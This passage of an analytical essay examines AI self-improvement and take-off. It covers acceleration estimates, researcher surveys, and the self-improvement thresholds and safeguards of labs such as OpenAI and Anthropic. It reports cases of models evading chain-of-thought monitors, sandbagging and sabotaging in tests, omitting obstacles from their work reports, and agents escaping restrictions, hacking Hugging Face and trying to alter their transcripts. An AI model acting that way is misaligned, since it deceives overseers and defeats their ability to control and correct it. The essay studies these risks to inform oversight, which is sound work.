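### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that a take-off has begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic's inputs were still growing. AI could also have doubled the productivity of the company's research just once, after which progress would continue at a faster but steady rate.

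The paper estimates how strong the loop would have to be, in three steps:

1. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs also roughly triple. The return to research effort, *r*, is therefore about 1.
2. Across many models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the ECI. The paper assumes that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same.
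3. With *r* at 1, research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency does, or progress slows down. So 4.5 points have to double the research effort, which works out at about 15% for each point.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's whole research effort 15% more productive.

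The paper then roughly estimates how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, each point has added about 9%. That is below the 15% needed, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

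This calculation has a loose join, since the fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview and the 16 points from Opus 4.8. A larger problem is that both sides of the comparison are uncertain enough to change the answer. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and putting them into its formula gives these thresholds, if research inputs still triple each year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
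|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

In the bottom row, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough.

The 9% figure is probably much too high, though. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, and notes that labour is only a fraction of what goes into research. If that fraction is a third, even a true fourfold gain for staff would raise total research effort by only about 3% per point. The loop would then have to be roughly five times stronger to sustain itself.

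That is the lower end of Ramez Naam's range of 5 to 10 times, also from September 2026. In the economics paper's terms, a shortfall that large means those 16 points multiplied total research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6. This seems more realistic than a fourfold rise, given how little staff surveys can establish. A loop 40% short of its threshold is more urgent than one 90% short, and which estimate one gets depends mostly on whether one counts the speed-up of engineers or of research as a whole.

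Both estimates are averages over the past, however, and the paper predicts that the value of each point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Anthropic's staff became twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to its successor, and if the whole research effort doubled with them, the loop would have passed the threshold as long as the new model was less than 4.5 points better. Neither doubling is established, and the second is doubtful for the reasons already given. But a laboratory could check both after every new model, and it would learn more from the latest step than from an average over sixteen points.

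A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it ten times cheaper again leaves training just under 2 times as efficient as it was at the start. The paper calls this kind of rise a growth spurt. Someone who measured only the first improvement would see a sharp acceleration but couldn't tell from that measurement that it was nearly over.

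The paper also distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. METR's assessment mostly covers the narrow kind, so it is decent evidence about the AI progress that contributes to self-improvement, but much weaker evidence about how quickly AI is improving at everything else.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagreed on these questions before the recent measurements came out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

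Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path for the near future, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about whether explosive growth would follow, with academics more sceptical than researchers at the frontier companies, and they did not agree on timing.

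The division is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI does, which academics can only guess at. They have also chosen to work at companies that are betting on rapid progress, and may own shares in them. The sample is too small to separate these explanations, and it probably leans towards people who take self-improvement seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found some of the 25 through papers on recursive self-improvement and another ten through personal contacts and recommendations. It would be wrong to infer that 80% of AI researchers share the interviewees' view of the risk.

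In a forecasting study that METR ran in the same year, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 8%. A threefold pace is at the top of METR's range for Anthropic in October 2026. Those forecasts may still prove right, since METR's central figure is only about twofold and covers one company, but three years remain for the pace to rise.

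Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half also expected companies to keep the most capable research models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use mainly thought that a release would help competitors and that scarce compute would be more useful in a company's own research. METR's assessment supports them so far, because the clearest signs of acceleration come from models that Anthropic had not released. In October, the public models showed much less acceleration.

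## What today's AGI projects do about take-off

Companies that keep their best research models to themselves also write most of the rules for using them. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, where they define dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and state what they will do when a model reaches one. A developer with a threshold for self-improvement has at least the beginnings of a plan for take-off. How good the plan is depends on where the threshold lies, how the developer tests for it, what has to happen when a model crosses it, and who checks.

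Developers also revise these policies, so a company may since have changed a threshold it committed to in 2025.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI pursues automated research openly, as its announcement of a "research intern" in September 2026 showed. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as working to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

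OpenAI's rules are in its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists self-improvement as one of three "tracked" categories, along with biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI tracks a capability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Each category has two levels: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open up new ones.

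For self-improvement, the framework of April 2025 defined the levels more exactly:

- A model is at High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.
- A model is at Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs is enough. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI's example was to go from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

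The speed sign comes late. If "several months" means three, then at five times the 2024 pace OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress, or about three new generations of model, before it could confirm that the pace had lasted. To get a warning in time, the company would need the other sign, but testing whether a model is a superhuman research scientist is much harder than measuring the time between models.

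The gap between the levels is also wide. METR estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier one, well short of the fivefold increase in the speed condition for Critical. A company at that pace could double it again without meeting the condition, but its staff would then have half as long to study each model before the next one.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. Requiring safeguards only before deployment makes sense for biological weapons, since the main danger begins when outsiders can use the model. With self-improvement, the danger begins when the company uses the model to help develop its successor, which can happen months before anyone outside sees it. So the safeguards required at High do little about take-off unless "deployment" includes the company's own use.

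Under the strictest rule in the 2025 framework, OpenAI undertook to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI has since had a model at Critical, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company paused the work on Astra that did not comply with its new safeguards until that work complied. A Critical rating for self-improvement might well also lead to a halt that lasts only until OpenAI installs new controls.

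OpenAI's leadership would make the decision after a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own safety leaders reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

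Those conditions are sensible for a race to release products, but less so for a race in automated research, because a rival may never release its most dangerous system. OpenAI would then be under pressure from a competitor whose safeguards it couldn't see, and the clause wouldn't apply.

OpenAI anticipated one feature of fast self-improvement. It said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Changing an agent's tools or instructions can take hours, while a panel of experts can take weeks to examine one version.

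### The first released model at High

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, is the first model the company has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra's cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, fell below that level. Both models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry.

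OpenAI's released models moved quickly from below High to High for self-improvement. OpenAI had placed every model in the GPT-5.6 family, which came out in July, below High. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, must also have been below High if GPT-6.2 Astra was the "first released" model to reach it. OpenAI crossed the threshold eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release. An earlier model could still have reached High inside the company without being released.

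The blogger thezvi, who gives OpenAI credit for admitting the rating plainly, lists the five tests behind it:

- *Internal Research Debugging* gives the model the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and asks what went wrong.
- *KernelGen 1P* asks for a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version, with the same output.
- *NanoGPT* asks the model to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
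- *PostTrainBench Lite* asks it to make an already trained model better at a particular task, with limited time and compute.
- *MLE-Bench Revised* asks it to build a prediction model from competition data, then scores the predictions on examples it hasn't seen.

OpenAI's tests cover real parts of AI research, including both quick savings in running costs and training methods that can't be used until the next large model. They are therefore better than a general coding exam would be.

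But in four of the five tests, the model has to improve a number, the kind of research agents were already best at. Thezvi calls the rise in the NanoGPT score a huge jump and takes it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from unhelpful to very helpful on a task. The rise is much weaker evidence about tasks with no score to raise. The debugging test comes closer to testing the judgement that agents lack, but somebody at OpenAI has already found the answer, and none of the five tests requires the model to choose a question worth studying.

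The tests also examine one model on one task at a time, whereas a take-off depends on what happens over several rounds of self-improvement. Laboratories could test their own models with the same repeated comparison that would settle the question for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Judging by its headings, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has another gap. It has sections on tests for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but its self-improvement sections cover only tests for High and "additional informational assessments". GPT-6.2 Astra is now at High, so the only level left to watch for is Critical, the level that describes a take-off.

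### Two models on either side of the line

GPT-6.2 Sol shows how capable a model just below a threshold can be. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Many OpenAI employees use Sol as their default model, including for technical work. Thezvi notes that the two models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, though they differ clearly on other tests.

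If OpenAI's own costs follow the same ratio, a given set of computers could do about five times as much of this coding with Sol as with Astra. Sol might then speed up research more than Astra in a laboratory that is short of programmers, even though Sol is below the threshold. Astra would still be useful for hard problems that Sol can't solve. The 2025 definition of High is about the help researchers actually get, so it could in principle cover both effects, but a set of tests that rates each model separately can't measure both.

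Falling costs raise the same difficulty over time. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run. The saving came partly from lower prices and partly from the model needing less text to reach an answer. If the cost to OpenAI fell by as much, the company could run about three times as many agents on the same hardware as it could in September, even if no agent had become more capable. The economic models of a take-off describe this growth in AI labour, and a developer could track it by measuring how much research work its computers can do in a day.

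### What OpenAI expects to go wrong

OpenAI's description of the dangers, which thezvi quotes, is more specific than the thresholds. A model that does research could corrupt the work that later decisions depend on, for example by changing test code or results, producing unsuitable training data, putting weaknesses into research software, or misleading researchers about an experiment. This might cause no immediate harm, but if the corrupted work got past automated checks and human reviewers, it could compromise the next models and the safety measures meant for them.

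Research agents might also get hold of passwords or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run without authorisation.

The first danger, that an agent spoils an experiment, separates self-improvement from other risks. The damage affects a model that doesn't exist yet, so there is no user to notice and complain, as a customer can when an agent damages their files. OpenAI had clearly thought about take-off as something that happens in a laboratory, where the weak points are the data and the tests.

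The safeguards follow the life of a model. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, put sandboxes (closed computing environments) first, during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring come next, when staff start to use the model, and protection against misuse comes with its release. OpenAI had tightened the middle stage for GPT-6 Astra:

1. The company encrypts saved copies of the model and restricts who can use them.
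2. The model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it at all.
3. It then works for an initial period under restrictions before it becomes widely available as a coding agent.
4. Monitors watch everything it does with tools, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They alert people who can stop the work.

OpenAI says the framework required safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. In practice, these safeguards also help with take-off, since an agent that can't leave its sandbox or hide its actions is easier to supervise whatever it is working on. But the requirement came from a rating for hacking, so a model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking might not have triggered it.

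OpenAI tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement per task reduces the company's total number of incidents only if the number of tasks less than doubles, and OpenAI's use of coding agents had been growing much faster than that.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising. OpenAI also trains its models against an AI attacker that tries to make them misbehave. In one set of tests, half the attacks came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. This is a modest version of the separation Drexler wanted between the system that does the work and the system that checks it. The separation is sensible because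 a model may learn to resist a familiar attacker without becoming safer in general.

### Tests that a model can see through

All of this depends on knowing what a model is doing, and OpenAI reports that this is getting harder. It found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

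OpenAI points out that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The results therefore show how well the model can evade monitors, but there is much less evidence that it does so without being told to.

Still, a threshold for self-improvement works only if tests show what a model can do, and that is in doubt. A model that can underperform undetected can stay below High or Critical for as long as it has an incentive to. OpenAI's 2025 framework put deliberate underperformance in a separate group of "research" categories, for risks that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's tracked threshold for self-improvement therefore depends on detecting underperformance, which it still treated as a research problem.

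OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, says GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it is being tested, and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models are also more likely to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. An agent that omits the reason an experiment may be invalid can corrupt research even without a hidden goal, if a researcher believes its summary.

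*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment". Pachocki also thought it "very valid" to worry that models could come to disable or evade their monitors. OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing ways to shut its models down automatically, which would at least remove the delay while a person responds to an alert.

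### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI has shown that it can pause development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company paused some model development for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after two models it was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bensinger adds that OpenAI paused partly to make sure it could monitor its models. It paused training again in September, after its agents again got round restrictions on what they could access.

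OpenAI stopped because its agents had escaped their limits. Nobody claimed that AI research had started to go too fast, so neither pause was a response to take-off. The failures are still relevant to take-off because a company that can't confine an agent during a test would have trouble confining thousands of agents that are designing their successor.

The pauses are also a poor guide to what would happen in a take-off, because Hugging Face was there to notice the break-in. When research speeds up, there is no outside victim to notice, so the company would have to stop based on its own measurements, when its models were improving fastest and a pause would set it back most. Pachocki said that OpenAI has to be willing "to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it isn't confident enough about safety. That is the right intention, but his statement doesn't include a figure at which OpenAI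 would start to slow down.

### Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI about how much of its research is done by AI, and has allowed more outside scrutiny of the subject. Its thresholds have also changed more.

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. The lower level already required Anthropic to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. This requirement applied even to a model used only by Anthropic's staff, so it was closer to the worry about take-off than a rule about customers would be.

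The upper level was harder to use, because people can disagree for a long time about what counts as "dramatic". The August 2026 Risk Report was easier to check, because Anthropic gave a number for the speed-up and let METR see the evidence. Anthropic and METR both judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and METR could pinpoint its disagreement with Anthropic over whether the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

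It is now less certain what happens when a model crosses a threshold. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. One argument for dropping the pledge is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. But without it, the policy commits Anthropic only to assess and report. The Straits Times reports that on 31 August Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, which would make a pause easier to keep. Until the other companies agree, Anthropic's managers still decide how fast it goes.

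### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the first when its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could replace, at about the same cost, any team at Google that worked on improving AI.

The first threshold is about results, so it shares a weakness with OpenAI's speed sign, which is that faster progress counts only once somebody has observed it. Its advantage is that it doesn't require a test that the model might recognize. If Google had seen a doubling like the one METR measured at Anthropic, it would have been hard to deny that this was substantial.

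The second threshold could give earlier warning, but its cost condition may delay the warning and then let it arrive suddenly. A model that can do a team's work at ten times the team's cost is below the threshold. If running costs then fell to a third every eleven weeks, as they did for customers between OpenAI's two versions of Astra, the same ability would cost no more than the team in under six months. A company that waited for the threshold before acting would lose those months of preparation.

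Google DeepMind's framework addressed models that stay inside the company more directly than OpenAI's did. The 2025 version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds. The company had a practical reason to consider this, since AlphaEvolve had already slightly sped up the training of the company's Gemini models.

### Meta, xAI, China and the start-ups

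Meta is the clearest example of a company that talked about self-improvement without setting a threshold for it. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. The framework Meta had published that February set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons but none for AI research, so it did not specify any level of self-improvement at which Meta had to act.

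The framework xAI published in August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. It measured loss of control mainly by how often a model lies under pressure. Honest answers would help anyone supervising automated research, but a perfectly honest model could still speed up research beyond what people could follow, and the framework defined no level for such a speed-up.

In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute in China, tested a range of its own and other developers' models for several severe risks, including AI research that escapes human control. Such an assessment differs from a company's commitment to act on the results.

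The start-up Recursive has made self-improvement its purpose and advertises it as safe. The old charge of forgetting take-off doesn't apply to a start-up of this kind. The question for it, as for OpenAI, is at what measured level of ability it would do something differently.

### Who checks from outside

The rating that mattered most in November 2026 was OpenAI's judgement of its own model. thezvi describes outside evaluations of GPT-6.2's biological risk by Sequitur Research and SecureBio, and of its cyber risk by the UK's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular. But the five self-improvement tests are OpenAI's, and two of them use its own failed experiments and chips, which makes them realistic but hard for anyone else to repeat.

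Outside evaluators are useful even when they can't settle a question. Sequitur found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities where OpenAI's tests had found very little change. If an outside evaluator had also run self-improvement tests, the public would know whether the model's self-improvement rating depended as much on who did the testing.

Courts may become another check. EconoTimes reports that Californian nonprofits have sued five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. The second ban would forbid the laboratory loop itself, however capable the models were. A court would also have to decide when an assistant that does most of a project from one instruction has begun to direct it, which no framework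 has defined.

The table gives the answers for the four developers whose frameworks can be compared most directly. Some of these rules may have changed since the dates shown.

| Developer | Self-improvement as an aim | Threshold | How it is tested | What follows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, through automated research | High and Critical (April 2025) | Five tests of research tasks (November 2026) | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | Its own advisory group, then its leadership |
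| Anthropic | Yes, through automated research | Two levels in 2025; policy rewritten in February 2026 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up research | Assessment and reporting; no general pledge to pause | Anthropic, with reviews by METR |
| Google DeepMind | Uses AI to speed up its own training | Acceleration and automation (September 2025) | Research tasks and observed progress | Safety reviews, including for large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind |
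| Meta | Reported early signs in July 2025 | None in the framework of February 2025 | No threshold to test for | No stated step | No stated check |

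## How take-off should count in judging an AGI project

Funders, regulators and job seekers may ask whether an AGI project takes take-off seriously. To answer well, they need to judge separately how likely the project is to reach AGI, how dangerous its success would be, and how responsibly its staff run it.

### Likelihood, danger and conduct

A design that can improve itself may be more likely to reach AGI, because it can keep making progress after its programmers have run out of ideas. But it shouldn't get too much credit for this, because Yudkowsky himself thought self-improvement was no shortcut, and language models have improved a lot without rewriting themselves.

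The ability to self-improve also makes success more dangerous, because it leaves people less time between the first version that could reveal a fault and the first version that could do great harm. Ord adds that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that a leader's AI could get so far ahead of a rival only a few months behind that the winner takes everything. A design well suited to self-improvement can score well on likelihood of success and badly on danger for the same reason. A single overall mark would hide both results by making the project look average.

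Conduct depends on what the staff know about their system and what they do about it. They can be careful or careless whether or not the design is dangerous. Critics who call a project a dead end doubt that it will succeed, while those who say it has no plan object to its conduct.

Suppose a careless project has a 0.1% chance of reaching AGI and would cause a disaster half the time if it did. A careful project has a 30% chance of reaching AGI and would cause a disaster 5% of the time. The careless project's overall chance of causing a disaster is 0.05%, and the careful one's is 1.5%, thirty times as high. A reviewer can fairly blame the careless team more and still give the careful one most of the available scrutiny.

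### What each view of take-off asks for

If take-off is hard, a project has to show that it is ready before the system runs, because there may be no time for corrections afterwards. In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that an AI would have to make a billion changes to itself in a row without altering its final goals. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of altering them, the goals would survive all billion changes only 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require a risk of about one in 100 billion per change. Testers would need some 300 billion trials without a failure to be reasonably sure the risk was that low. Yudkowsky thought testing wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because the AI's later situations wouldn't resemble the tests, so he wanted new mathematics.

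A laboratory loop has far fewer steps. For a 99% chance of keeping the goals intact over ten generations, the failure rate must be no more than about one in 1,000 per generation. But no laboratory can train the same generation thousands of times to measure that rate.

Nobody can supply a proof of this kind today, so strictly demanding one amounts to telling the project not to start. A project could meet a weaker demand now. Before running the system, the project's staff could show that it can't leave its computers and that they have practised shutting it down, and they could state which test result would make them do so.

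If take-off is gradual, the best evidence is a project's record of noticing and correcting faults. An evaluator can ask who found each fault, how long it had been there, how long the repair took and whether it came back. OpenAI's record includes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given cyber tests to roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. On this view, the break-in counts less against OpenAI than its agents getting round their restrictions again within months. The attempted tampering should also concern evaluators, because a record of faults is useful only if the AI can't edit it. A spotless record isn't always a good sign either, because the project may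 not have looked for faults.

If the self-improvement loop is weak, an AGI project needs roughly the same standards as other risky products. Hanson compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, who he said should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they can pay for any harm their dogs do. Insurers who feared large claims would test for possible harms and slow development where necessary.

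Liability works only if the developer can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability would give it a hundredth of the incentive it should have. Hanson also saw this gap and allowed that it might justify wider regulation.

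### Friendly projects and friendly products

In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", a December 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson distinguished two worries. The worry about projects is whether a race to build AI will make winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. The worry about products is whether the AIs will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Yudkowsky immediately replied that his worry was about products.

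Hanson's distinction counts against judging a project by its founders' intentions. Builders already have a strong reason to want an AI that doesn't rebel against them, so good intentions do little to distinguish one project from another. Hanson expected products to fail mainly through poor judgement, with builders overestimating their control over an AI. A kind founder can make that mistake as easily as a greedy one. Yudkowsky's reply supports this, because he wrote that despite his good intentions he did not know how to build a Friendly AI.

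Hanson also thought the main problem was the most biased project leaders, not the typical ones. Suppose running a certain system would be a mistake, and each of 20 projects has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to run it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one project runs it is 88%. Making the average project more careful may therefore achieve little if the most confident team doesn't change.

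If every project agreed that the problem was very serious, Hanson expected them to isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development enough to keep track of it. Yudkowsky replied that these precautions would all fail without the missing mathematics. Hanson then asked why tests on AIs of nearly human ability should reveal nothing about what more capable AIs will value. Imperfect tests do provide some evidence, but how much depends on how closely the later system resembles the tested one, and fast self-improvement makes the two differ sooner.

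Hanson proposed that rival AI projects buy shares in one another as a remedy for the race between them. Each project would then lose less if a rival won, so it would be less tempted to cut corners. But the shares would not protect anyone if the winner's AI rebelled.

Evaluators can ask questions whose answers they can check, rather than questions about motives. They can find out who owns the project, who can stop it, what evidence the staff have that they control the system, and whether people who disagree with the leader can see that evidence.

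### Whether the checks can keep up

An outsider can use arithmetic to check whether a project's safety reviews suit the speed it expects. Suppose a review takes three months and AI progress is ten times as fast as today, which Chan and colleagues calculate could happen about a year and a half after full automation. If research continues during the review, the laboratory will make thirty months of progress at today's pace before the reviewers finish, so even an accurate report will describe a badly outdated model.

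To turn this into a general test, let *T* be the length of the review in months and *a* the pace of progress compared with today's. Let *M* be the difference between one generation and the next, measured in months of progress at today's pace. A new generation then arrives every *M*/*a* months, and the review finishes in time only if

*T* ≤ *M* / *a*, which is the same as *a* ≤ *M* / *T*.

If each generation represents six months of progress at today's pace, a three-month review can keep up until the pace doubles. At ten times today's pace, five generations arrive during one review.

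The laboratory could instead make each model wait for its review before it starts work on a successor. Each generation would then take *M*/*a* + *T* months:

| Pace of research | Progress during a three-month review, at today's pace | Longest review that keeps up | Actual pace if each model waits three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 6 months | 0.7 times today's |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months | Today's |
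| 5 times | 15 months | 5 weeks | 1.4 times today's |
| 10 times | 30 months | 18 days | 1.7 times today's |

However fast the research becomes, the pace in the last column can't exceed *M*/*T*, which is twice today's. So a laboratory can't move at ten times today's pace and also have a three-month review that actually delays the next model. If its leaders predict that pace and promise that review, one can ask which they expect to give up.

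With enough teams, a project can review every generation by working on several models at once, but at ten times the pace each report still arrives five generations late. *T* also has to include the time to decide what to do about a fault and repair it, which may be longer than the test. *M* can also be smaller than it looks, because even a minor change, such as a new tool, may make an old test result unreliable.

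AI can do some of the checking, which would shorten *T*, though nobody yet knows how to rely on AI to oversee AI. To keep up, checking has to speed up about as much as research does, and Ord thinks it probably won't. He expects a fast loop to speed up AI's abilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company or society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues give an example from outside the laboratory. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

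The test matters even if progress doesn't become ten times faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025, a three-month review at Anthropic now covers about as much progress as a six-month review did then.

### False alarms and missed take-offs

Nobody knows whether a take-off will happen, so anyone judging a project has to weigh the risk of slowing down for one that never comes against the risk of not slowing down for one that does. If a project slows down unnecessarily, everyone waits longer for the benefits of its AI. Those may include medical treatments, in which case some patients will die waiting. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse emergency powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one. A false alarm may also make people ignore later warnings.

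If a take-off comes and nobody has prepared, it may be too late to start preparing. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and people who have lost control of a highly capable AI may never regain it. A false alarm, by contrast, can be corrected as soon as better evidence arrives.

A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a dangerous take-off, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss that the precaution would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times the cost of keeping good records of how much research AI does, and the records would prevent 5% of it. They are then worth keeping if *p* is above 2%. A year-long halt might prevent half the loss but cost 200 times as much as the records, so it would be justified only if *p* were above 40%. The figures are invented, but they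 show how a sceptic and a believer could disagree about a halt and still agree on the records.

Some people worry that this reasoning lets tiny probabilities of enormous losses justify anything. Hanson saw the same problem with UberTool, his imaginary company. Even a very small chance of taking over the world economy could make the company worth funding, so he asked what evidence would show that it had even that chance. The same question applies to disasters. One can always imagine a take-off that kills everyone, or a delay that prevents AI from stopping a deadly plague, but without evidence about either, they don't help anyone decide.

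The case for preparing can rest on larger probabilities than these. Even the superforecasters in METR's study gave a threefold acceleration a median probability of 8%. That is the probability of faster progress, not of disaster, but if only one in four such accelerations were dangerous, the probability of a dangerous one would be 2%. In the example, that is at the threshold for keeping records and far below the threshold for the halt.

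### Whether one project's restraint makes a difference

A delay can harm a project much more than it harms society. If all projects pause for three months, everything arrives three months later. If only one project pauses for three months while its rivals work at ten times today's pace, it falls behind by thirty months of today's progress. The rivals may also be less careful, so many people conclude that one project's restraint is useless.

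Companies have accepted much of this argument. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. But the pause would begin only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The proposals didn't settle what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

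Competition makes restraint useless only if a rival would build an equally dangerous system just as soon. A project with a three-month lead can spend three months on a review before anyone catches up, although it can do this only once. If rivals depend on copying its work, its pause will slow them down a little too. Hanson wanted more leaks and shared standards so that no project would dominate the others, but these would also shrink the lead that lets a careful project stop for a review.

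Competition is also no reason to skip measures that barely slow a project down. A company can measure how much AI speeds up its research, publish the figure at which it would stop if others did too, and let outsiders check. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance with an agreement before one exists. A company that says it would join a common pause can show it is sincere by helping to develop those methods and trying them on itself.

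### Yardsticks for readiness

Several published proposals could serve as yardsticks for a project, but they differ in how much they have to do with take-off:

| Yardstick | Items that measure readiness for take-off | Items that measure general good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Reports on how much research AI does and how fast AI improves; limits on how much capabilities may rise in a period; ways to pause AI research in data centres | Defences against misuse; safeguards on governments' own use of AI |
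| Ord | Monitoring; human control; monthly speed limits; enforced pauses; bans on some approaches | None |
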